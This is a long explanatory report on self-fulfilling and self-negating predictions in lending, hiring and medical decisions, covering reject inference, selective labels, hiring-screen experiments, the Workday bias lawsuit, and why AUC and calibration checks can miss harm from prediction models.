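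Displaying accurate odds can make them wrong. Suppose a card company has been approving 900 of every 1,000 applicants from a website, and the site begins to advertise "90% odds". If the message attracts 500 more people with weaker records, and the company approves 100 of them, the approval rate falls to 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67%, so the prediction is self-negating. The FTC did not allege that this had happened, but the possibility means that a website cannot test its displayed odds using data from people who applied before the odds appeared.

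The people refused often ended up with lower scores instead, because the card companies' checks were recorded as inquiries. This made their next application weaker. On Duarte and Fonseca's evidence, a lower score could make someone whose record was already poor more likely to default.

Approval odds that are too low are harder to detect because people who heed them don't apply, which leaves no decision to check the odds against. The denial warnings sold to clinics have the same problem.

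### Guessing how the refused would have repaid

Reject inference is a lender's attempt to estimate whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. The lender approves 50, of whom 45 repay, and refuses the other 50. The common methods give very different estimates of how many of the 100 would have repaid if all had been approved.

| Method | Assumption about the 50 refused | Estimated repayers out of 100 |
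|---|---|---|
| Label all as defaulters | None would have repaid | 45 |
| Parceling | They would default more often than the approved, here twice as often | 85 |
| Reweighting | They would repay as often as approved applicants with the same details | 90 |
| Hard cutoff | All would have repaid, because their score is above a chosen limit | 95 |

All four answers fit the lender's records equally well. Reweighting makes the same assumption as the simple estimate described earlier, so it fails if loan officers refused people for good reasons they didn't record.

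Reweighting also fails where no approved applicants resemble the refused ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the American online lender LendingClub in 2012. About 46% of the applicants had credit scores below 660, and LendingClub did not fund any of them. The recorded loan amounts are also not quite comparable, because the files give the amount refused applicants requested but the amount borrowers received, which LendingClub had sometimes reduced.

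More sophisticated methods model the lender's decision together with repayment. One method uses a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not itself influence the lender's decision. If approval rates still differ with that characteristic, the difference shows how closely the lender's other information tracked repayment.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, revisited a 2013 study he had co-written about a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The study's shadow variable was the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address, which barely affected acceptance. Bücker found that it also barely predicted repayment, which made it unsuitable. None of the other 12 characteristics would have worked either. Only the credit bureau score predicted repayment strongly enough, but it was also among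 the strongest influences on acceptance.

This was to be expected, because a bank that wants to predict repayment has good reason to use every characteristic that predicts it. The statistician is then left with no predictive characteristic that the bank hasn't already used. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014.

### Lending to people the model would refuse

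The only direct way to find out whether refused applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. Few researchers have had data from such loans. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used loans from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the normal way.

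These numbers give a rough estimate of how many refusals were correct. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of accepted applicants and 66% of all applicants would fall behind, then between 73% and 84% of the refused would too. Most refusals were therefore correct, but between 16% and 27% of the refused would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with nine methods of reject inference and tested them on the randomly approved loans. Only four did better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants with the best scores.

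| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all refused as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Their own method leaves out the refused applicants who are least like past borrowers, since a model trained on borrowers has little basis for judging them. Of the rest, it labels only those with the most confident predictions. The gain is modest, at about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter, which assumes that the old model was always right to refuse, gave the worst results.

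Including refused applicants mattered much more for measuring a model than for training it. When the researchers tested a model only on accepted borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was off by about 0.12. They reduced the error to about 0.01 by adding refused applicants to the test, randomly labeling each one as defaulting or repaying based on an earlier model's estimate of their chance of default, and averaging the results over many rounds of labeling. In a simulation with 500 rounds of lending and retraining, the usual test on accepted borrowers gave an expected default rate of about 1% for newly accepted loans, but the true rate was 21%.

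This may help explain why experts still disagree about reject inference. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some consider it good practice with moderate benefits, and others think any benefit is pure chance. Most studies have tested the methods on accepted borrowers, which Kozodoi and colleagues show is misleading.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy falls only slightly when lenders repeatedly retrain their models on accepted borrowers, so a lender that monitors accuracy may not notice a problem. In a later paper, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) simulated lenders that deliberately approve some applicants they would otherwise refuse. Accuracy was highest when lenders made no such loans, but making them improved the quality of refusals. Approving 2% to 5% of these applicants was enough to show how severe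 the feedback loop was.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates put the cost of this at close to zero. For a lender like Monedo, it would be somewhat higher, though still small. If Monedo refused 10,000 people and lent to a random 3% of them, it would make 300 loans, of which perhaps 230 would go bad. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average of $375 for small loans, so the lender would lose at most about $86,000 in principal. In return, it would know the default rate among the people it refuses to within about five percentage points. The same experiment would cost a mortgage lender more.

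### What carries over to medical approvals

When a lender wrongly approves someone, the borrower defaults, the lender loses money, and the default becomes training data for the next model, so only wrongful refusals stay hidden. When an insurer trains a model on its own decisions, both kinds of error stay hidden, because its records show whether an injection was approved but not whether the patient needed it.

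The feedback can also be much stronger for approval scores than for credit scores. A credit score can affect the outcome it predicts only through the borrower's finances and choices, and the evidence suggests that this happens mainly to people who already have poor records. Duarte and Fonseca's 13% estimate is a minimum for that group, but it is far below the complete dependence that arises when reviewers copy an approval score.

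The reasoning about loan applications also applies well to clinics' requests for insurance approval. A clinic that spends $20 on each request with a 50% chance of approval spends an average of $40 per approval, just as a borrower who spends c on each application with a chance p of approval spends an average of c/p per approval. A borrower can try another lender, but a patient usually has only one insurer, so the clinic is more likely to change the treatment or drop the request. A model that counts earlier denials against a patient would work much like a credit score that falls with every inquiry.

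Interest rates have no close equivalent when an insurer reviews treatment requests, since it doesn't charge a patient more for an injection it expects to refuse. The nearest is delay, which can change the patient's condition as a high rate might change a borrower's finances.

Insurers would need something like reject inference only if they trained their models on medical results. They could then approve a random sample of requests they would normally refuse, but the results would be harder to interpret than loan repayments. A patient's back pain may improve with or without an injection, whereas only someone who gets a loan can default on it. To learn whether the refused patients needed the treatment, insurers would also have to follow those who didn't get it.

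## How hiring screens change who applies and who gets to perform

Employers, like lenders, have a problem of selective labels, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Employers' expectations can also change applicants, because people who expect to be turned down have less reason to learn the skills a job needs, much as discouraged borrowers have little reason to apply for a loan. Once people are hired, their managers' expectations can affect how well they perform.

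### Two beliefs that both come true

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents the classic model of low expectations and skills. Employers can see which of two groups a worker belongs to, but not whether the worker is qualified for a better job. Workers first decide whether to become qualified, which takes more money or effort for some people than for others. They then take an imperfect test, and an employer decides who gets the better job.

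Suppose the workers' costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and the better job is worth $5,000 to each of them. Half of the qualified workers pass the test and half get an unclear result. Of the unqualified workers, 20% get an unclear result and 80% fail. An employer gains as much from promoting a qualified worker as it loses from promoting an unqualified one, so it promotes workers with unclear results only if most of them are qualified.

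If employers accept unclear results, becoming qualified raises a worker's chance of the better job from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth $4,000, so the 40% of workers who can qualify for less than $4,000 do so. If employers reject unclear results, becoming qualified raises the chance from 0% to 50%. That increase is worth $2,500, so only the 25% of workers who can qualify for less than that do so.

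| Out of 1,000 workers | Employers accept unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Become qualified | 400 | 250 |
| Get an unclear result | 320 | 275 |
| Qualified share of those with an unclear result | 63% | 45% |
| Get the better job | 520 | 125 |

Each policy is right for the share of qualified workers it leads to. An employer that expects 40% of a group to be qualified should accept the group's unclear results, and one that expects 25% should reject them. If employers hold the first belief about one group and the second about another, their experience will confirm both beliefs, even though the groups began with identical costs and abilities. Each belief is also performatively stable. The result depends on the starting estimate, as in the earlier example of a cutoff that keeps two types of request apart. A first estimate of 28% would lead to 25%, and one of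 29% would lead to 40%.

Employers also lose from the lower belief. If an employer gains one unit from each qualified promotion and loses one from each unqualified promotion, accepting unclear results earns 400 − 120 = 280 units, compared with 125 for rejecting them. But a single employer can't move from the lower payoff to the higher one by changing its own policy, because workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together, or a government would have to intervene.

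A rule requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate would end the difference in this example, but it can fail in others. Suppose the better job is worth $8,000, and promoting an unqualified worker costs an employer twice what it gains from promoting a qualified one. The two self-confirming shares are then 64% and 40%. If the second group is a small minority, employers can comply most cheaply by promoting all its members with unclear results and about 44% of those who fail. Members of that group then gain less from becoming qualified, and their qualified share falls from 40% to 36%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

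The model proves that a false starting belief can sustain itself among rational employers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. It also assumes fixed pay. If workers could post a bond and forfeit it if unqualified, employers could afford to take a chance on them, and the false belief might not last.

### Cashiers and their managers

In Coate and Loury's model, expectations affect performance only through the skills people bring to the job. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) tested whether a manager's expectations also affect how well people use those skills. They followed 204 new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets, 28% of whom had names of North African or Sub-Saharan African origin.

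The cashiers worked under different managers on different days. A computer program set their shifts to match expected demand and the preferences of senior staff, but new cashiers could not submit preferences. Glover and colleagues checked that minority and majority cashiers worked with the more biased managers at similar times and under similar conditions.

The managers took an implicit association test for bias, in which they sorted names and adjectives as quickly as they could. Managers got a higher bias score if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent" than when French names did. About two-thirds showed moderate to severe bias.

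Glover and colleagues then compared each cashier's performance on days with more and less biased managers. Biased managers might simply be worse managers, so the researchers subtracted the change among majority cashiers from the change among minority cashiers.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers of a manager one standard deviation more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | 1.0 percentage point higher |
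| Time at work, compared with schedule | About zero | 3.3 minutes less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds longer |

The effects on speed are small, but the rise in absence is large compared with the average, and a new cashier could lose the job after three absences. The true effects may be larger, because the test is a noisy measure of bias. When people take such tests twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.56, and Glover and colleagues estimate that this noise alone would shrink the measured effects by a factor of 1.8.

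The best-supported explanation is that biased managers paid less attention to minority cashiers. In a later survey, minority cashiers didn't report that these managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks. They said biased managers assigned them less cleaning, which is the least popular task and one a manager has to ask someone to do in person. Minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember the biased managers. Cashiers overall scanned about 1.5 more items per minute when working with a manager they later remembered.

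Lack of attention from managers might directly explain part of the lost time. Under biased managers, minority cashiers were no more likely to leave before their shifts ended, but they stayed late less often, perhaps because those managers didn't ask them to. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effects. Only half the cashiers answered the survey, and the difference in how well they remembered managers is only marginally statistically significant. Glover and colleagues also couldn't rule out that biased managers unconsciously triggered minority cashiers' doubts about their own abilities.

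### Why the average looked fair

A company that checked its average performance records would have found no problem. Glover and colleagues estimate that majority cashiers served 162 customers a day and minority cashiers about 165, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 176, or 9% more than majority cashiers. Those days made up about a ninth of the shifts, so they hardly affected the average.

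Glover and colleagues suggest that the company had set a higher bar for hiring minority cashiers because it expected them to perform worse than majority applicants with the same qualifications. On this account, the minority cashiers it hired were more capable, but they worked under worse conditions, so their average performance was ordinary. If the company had lowered the bar without changing how managers behaved, minority cashiers' average performance would probably have fallen below the majority's, and the records would have seemed to justify the higher bar.

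A hiring model trained on these averages would also miss the effect of manager bias. It would learn how well people performed under the managers they had, and score them as if that performance reflected only their own ability. To detect the problem, its developers would need to know who supervised each shift and have some shifts under unbiased managers for comparison. Comparing the managers' overall results would not have revealed it, because biased managers' teams performed no worse on average. Minority cashiers were a small part of each team, and majority cashiers may have worked slightly faster under biased managers.

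Glover and colleagues studied managers' own biases. If an employer showed managers a model's predicted performance score for each new employee, managers might neglect those with low scores in the same way, but the study did not test this.

### A résumé screen that looks for what it doesn't know

The cashiers had a chance to perform, but most applicants for professional jobs never get an interview. A résumé screen that learns from past interviews therefore gets no evidence about the kinds of people it rejects. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied this problem in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants from their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

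Li and colleagues built two models to choose whom to interview. Both estimated an applicant's chance of getting and accepting an offer if interviewed, and both added new results to their training data after every 100 applicants. The conventional model chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The other model, called an upper confidence bound algorithm, added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of hire + 1.96 × uncertainty.

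Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 9% with an uncertainty of 5 points. The conventional model ranks the first higher. The exploring model scores the first at 15.9 and the second at 18.8, so it selects the second for an interview. Uncertainty is highest for applicants who differ most from those in the training data, and it falls as the training data grows to include more people like them.

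| | Black or Hispanic share | Women's share | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13% | 34% | not known |
| Chosen by recruiters | 9% | 34% | 10% |
| Chosen by the conventional model | 4% | 41% | 32% |
| Chosen by the exploring model | 24% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose people whom the company was much more likely to hire, but the exploring model chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants. The company held 2,275 interviews in the test period, from January 2018 to April 2019. At the rates in the table, the conventional model would have given about 96 of them to Black or Hispanic applicants, and the exploring model about 550. In live use, the next version of the exploring model would therefore have far more evidence about these applicants. Gathering that evidence means interviewing some weaker candidates, which probably explains part of the five-point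 difference in the last column. The exploring model also chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than recruiters did when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from it.

#### Judging people nobody interviewed

The company had no interview results for many of the people the models chose, so Li and colleagues used three methods to estimate how those people would have done.

Li and colleagues began with applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. A model of the recruiters' preferences barely predicted which of these people the company would hire. The company hired 7% of those whom only this model ranked in its top quarter, and 18% of those whom only the conventional model ranked in its top quarter. This comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, and the recruiters might have been good at spotting hopeless applicants.

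To include those people, Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the ones a model would choose. This produced the hiring rates in the table. Like the same reweighting in lending, it fails if recruiters rejected people for good reasons that aren't in the data. Recruiters are less likely than lenders to have had such reasons, because they never met the applicants and saw little besides standardized résumé information.

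The third method tested that assumption. The company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters were good at spotting weak applicants, the company should have hired a larger share of the strict recruiters' picks, but it did not. Li and colleagues also found that, among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores.

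Three methods with different weaknesses all suggest that the models would have improved on the recruiters. None of them can show that the people chosen would have been better employees, because the label is again the institution's own decision. If the interviewers were prejudiced, both models learned to predict prejudiced decisions. The models' scores seemed to predict performance ratings and promotions better than the recruiters' preferences did, but this evidence is weak because Li and colleagues had those data for only a few of the people hired.

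The test also couldn't show how the exploring model would learn in practice. If it chose 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, Li and colleagues could add only those five results to its data. In live use it would learn faster, and its bonuses would shrink sooner. Any lasting gain in diversity would then depend on how well the newly interviewed applicants did.

Li and colleagues know of no employer that uses a model to explore by interviewing some applicants of uncertain quality. Some hiring tools are more likely to repeat past refusals than even the researchers' conventional model, because developers train them to predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview. Others count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure, which is the same mistake as labeling every refused borrower a defaulter. An insurer could explore similarly by approving some requests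 whose merit is uncertain.

### What applicants do when AI assesses them

A screen can also change its data by changing who applies. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023) ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Telling applicants that AI would assess them narrowed the gap between women's and men's application completion rates. Survey answers suggest this was because women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators.

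Keppeler (2024) found a less favorable response to AI in *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, a field experiment in which a public organization approached 2,000 potential candidates about jobs. Those who learned that the organization had used AI showed less interest. Both results can be right, because Avery and colleagues studied people who had already started to apply, while Keppeler studied people who had not asked to be considered. An employer that looked only at completed applications could miss the people who lost interest earlier.

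AI interviewers have done better than many recruiters expected. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI got 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days. Of those who had a choice, 78% chose AI, and applicants with lower test scores were more likely to do so. A model trained on this choice could learn to score applicants lower for preferring the AI interviewer.

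People may also present themselves differently when they think AI is assessing them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people who believed this emphasized their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion. A model trained on answers given to human interviewers might therefore misread answers given to AI.

In Coate and Loury's model, workers respond to employers by learning a skill, which Podimata would count as improvement rather than gaming. Other screens are easier to game. Li and colleagues mention an audit that found one résumé model most strongly favored applicants named Jared and those who had played high school lacrosse. An applicant who learned this could add lacrosse to a résumé without getting better at the work.

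Help with writing can make an application either more or less informative. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied almost half a million jobseekers on an online labor market. Those who were randomly offered software that corrected their writing were 8% more likely to be hired than those who weren't, and there was no sign that their employers were less satisfied. Fixing errors apparently made it easier for employers to judge applicants' abilities.

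Software that writes the whole application removes a signal of effort, as it may do with prior authorization forms. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines cover letters on the website Freelancer.com. Employers there valued letters tailored to the job, which took time to write, until AI writing tools arrived. In the paper's model of a market without this signal, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation based on the site's data, whereas Wiles and colleagues observed actual hiring in an experiment.

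None of these experiments examined what happens when a screen is retrained on the applicants it attracted. Such a screen might improve as more women complete their applications, or get worse as cover letters become more alike.

### One screen, many employers

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another. Suppose ten employers would each reject a good applicant 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject fewer than one such applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same screen with the same settings, all ten will reject 30% of them. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 report that 60% of the 100 largest American companies worked with a single hiring analytics firm, HireVue. In Coate and Loury's model, no single employer can change how much workers gain by becoming qualified, but a widely shared screen could do so by changing its standard.

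*Mobley v. Workday* may test how far hiring software has this effect. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that a federal judge had refused this year to dismiss claims against the company. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up that group and reject wider class actions that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. The company says that each customer chooses whether to turn on the disputed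 features and how to configure them, and that employers make the hiring decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the claim.

Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and almost 500 that had not. This is weak evidence of the features' effect, since people who got the job had no reason to join the lawsuit. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates for all similar applicants at both sets of employers. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated and will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

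## Why an accurate model can still be wrong or harmful

The French supermarkets' average records hid the losses that biased managers caused. The usual accuracy checks on a prediction model can hide harm in a similar way, because they compare predictions only with what happened, not with what would have happened under different decisions.

### Ranking and calibration

Developers usually check two kinds of accuracy, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases, and its most common measure is the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen approved request has a higher score than a randomly chosen denied one, counting ties as half. Calibration is how well the scores match actual approval rates. If a model is well calibrated, reviewers approve about 70% of the requests that score 0.70.

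A model can rank requests well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score keeps the ranking the same but makes the scores far too low. A model that gives every request the insurer's average approval rate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't rank the requests at all, so its AUC is 0.5. An insurer needs the ranking to decide which requests to examine closely, and it needs calibration to set a cutoff such as 0.90. Developers repeat the checks after deployment because patients, policies and record-keeping change.

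### When the ranking improves because patients do worse

A model can pass the ranking check and still harm people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to cut back because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and decides to treat only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who benefit most.

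Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumors and 500 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to patients with slow-growing tumors, but raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
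| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hundred more patients die within six months, and the AUC goes up because more of the deaths are now among patients with low scores.

The general proof covers a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose score is above a cutoff. The model sorts patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If a high score means a good outcome and the treatment never makes that outcome less likely, the AUC cannot fall. This holds however accurate the model was beforehand. Whether the change harmed anyone depends on what the hospital did before:

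| Earlier policy | Change in AUC | Model reserves treatment for good prospects | Model directs treatment to high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Rises | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat everyone | Falls | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Rises | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Falls | Harmful | Beneficial |

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Harm could occur even when the treatment's effect did not differ much between the two groups.

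### How well this fits approvals

These assumptions fit an insurer that predicts a medical result, such as pain relief from an injection, and begins to restrict a treatment it used to cover for everyone who asked. The insurer would also have to record how refused patients fared, and clinicians would have to keep sending the same mix of requests. Deterrence changes that mix. Most insurers also refused some requests before they had a model, so they can't use the table to diagnose harm.

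An ordinary approval model differs more fundamentally, because its label is the insurer's decision rather than a medical result. Its ranking can still improve while the decisions get worse. In the invented example, reviewers approve 80% of type A requests and 50% of type B, although independent clinicians would approve 70% of each. Suppose that after seeing the scores, reviewers approve 90% of type A and 40% of type B. The AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.77, and the insurer still approves 650 requests in all. But it now refuses at least 150 type B requests that the clinicians would approve, up from at least 100.

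A calibration check would reveal this change only if the insurer compared each score with the approval rate at that score. The average score is 0.65 and the overall approval rate is 65%, so the model looks calibrated on average, even though its scores are ten points off for both types.

### A model that is calibrated before and after

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would at first show a problem that the AUC didn't, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, it will predict 20% survival, and next year's records will match. The model will then look well calibrated, even though these patients still don't get radiotherapy.

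Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change any group's outcome rate. The model's score for each group must equal both the old rate and the new one, so the two rates are the same. For each group, then, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

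That conclusion is too strong for triage. An insurer that approves the same share of each type of request with half the reviewers has saved a lot of money. The proof also relies on each group having its own score. If two kinds of request both score 0.50, and reviewers start approving one kind ten percentage points more often and the other ten points less often, the score remains calibrated even though the decisions change for both.

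"Changed nothing" here also means no change from the past. Suppose new reviewers would have approved 70% of type B requests, but they follow the old score of 0.50 and approve 50%. The model is calibrated before and after, yet it has made the approval rate 20 percentage points lower than it would have been.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

The established medical example of a self-fulfilling prediction is withdrawing life support from patients who remain in a coma after their hearts have been restarted. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors expect severe brain damage. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may be reasonable, but nobody will find out if the prognosis was wrong.

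*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* reports that withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, occurring in 40% to 80% of comatose survivors. Many of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. The records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't use them to tell which predictions were mistaken.

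*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent estimate of the problem's size. It covers 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American center between 2010 and 2022. 620 woke and left the hospital alive, 340 were declared brain-dead or left unresponsive, and 1,431 died without it being clear whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of this last group because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, but doctors might have treated them less aggressively because their prospects seemed poor.

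Groups of three or four specialists, drawn from 38 around the world, reviewed every uncertain case. Each specialist independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert agreed | Every expert agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
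| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The study's headline figure of 64% includes every patient whom at least one expert gave a 1% chance or better. The median estimate was below 1%. On these figures, most of the deaths were probably unavoidable, but a small minority of patients had a meaningful chance.

Nobody can check these estimates against what would have happened. The experts knew that the patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common. When Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, the experts rated each one's chance of recovery above 25%. That suggests they can recognize good prospects, but it doesn't test their judgment of harder cases.

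Timing is another reason for caution, because half of the withdrawals of life support for poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. The patients whose doctors withdrew support were generally sicker, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of them would have woken.

Other evidence suggests that careful prognosis makes few such mistakes. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that combined several tests and usually waited at least seven days. Some of its patients stayed on life support despite poor findings, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them. These patients were not a random sample, but most hospitals have no such group for comparison.

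A prediction model could make the problem worse by turning past withdrawals of treatment into a rule. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model estimates a 0% chance for the next such patients. If the machine has since improved enough to save some of them, the hospital will not find out.

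### When effective help makes a warning look wrong

The opposite failure occurs when a useful warning looks wrong because it prompted effective treatment, as in Vaid and colleagues' simulations. In another example, from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model warns that patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are about to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure, and doctors prevent some of these drops with fluids and hydrocortisone.

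Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% risk of falling ill, and early treatment halves it. Doctors give the treatment when a model's risk score triggers an alert, which happens above 0.50. The model predicts 60 cases, but the patients are treated and only 30 fall ill, so the model seems to overestimate the risk twofold. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the score for similar patients falls to 0.30. The alerts stop, doctors no longer give the early treatment, and 60 of the next 100 patients fall ill. The next retraining raises the score to 0.60 again, and the alerts resume.

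Effective care can also mislead developers before they deploy a model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a case in which pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than others because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The prediction was accurate for patients who got that care, but using it to decide who could go without the care would have endangered patients with asthma.

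### Calibrated forecasts that are no use

With the complacent clinics, no single forecast could come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a similar example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, the government orders social distancing, which keeps infections low. Otherwise, there are many infections.

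Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasters can still be calibrated in such cases if they choose among forecasts at random. His method works however abruptly people's responses change with the forecast, but it assumes that the outcome stays within a fixed range, as a probability does, and that forecasts change outcomes without changing which cases come in. The last assumption is more likely to hold when reviewers react to a score than when clinicians stop sending requests.

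One version of the method works by balancing past errors. Before each forecast, the algorithm looks for a number near which the errors in its earlier forecasts for similar cases cancel out. If those forecasts were too low across the whole range, it forecasts 100%, and if they were too high, it forecasts 0%. Whatever happens next, the errors can't build up quickly in one direction. The finished predictor chooses at random among the rules the algorithm used along the way. Its average error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases cut the guaranteed error to a tenth. Developers can also require the forecasts to be calibrated within chosen groups, such as the patients of each clinic.

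In the pandemic example, a forecaster could announce a 50% chance of high infections half the time and slightly more than 50% the other half. Infections would be high after the first forecast and low after the second. They would therefore be high about half the time overall, and the forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated. But the government would in effect be deciding at random whether to impose social distancing.

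Two conditional forecasts would be much more useful here, one of many infections without social distancing and one of few infections with it. Both are correct whatever the government decides, because the forecast affects infections only through that decision. An insurer could similarly forecast a patient's pain with and without the injection.

Perdomo also showed that forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes are performatively stable if they are calibrated in his sense. He points out that someone looking only at the data produced under such forecasts might think the model had no influence. This is compatible with van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem requires the model to have been calibrated on data from before deployment as well, while Perdomo's forecasts need to match only the data they helped to produce. A calibration check made only after deployment therefore can't show whether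 the model changed nothing or almost every decision.

### Could training favor forecasts that make themselves true?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error on the data that results from its use into two parts, learning and steering. The learning part is the model's error on current data, and the steering part is the change in that error once people respond to the model.

The earlier comparison of a stable and an optimal model shows how fitting the data and steering outcomes can conflict. On the data that the stable model's scores produce, the optimal model's more extreme scores would fit worse, with an average squared error of 0.243 instead of 0.230. But once reviewers respond to the optimal model's scores, its error falls by 0.018 to 0.225, so steering lowers the error by more than the worse fit raises it.

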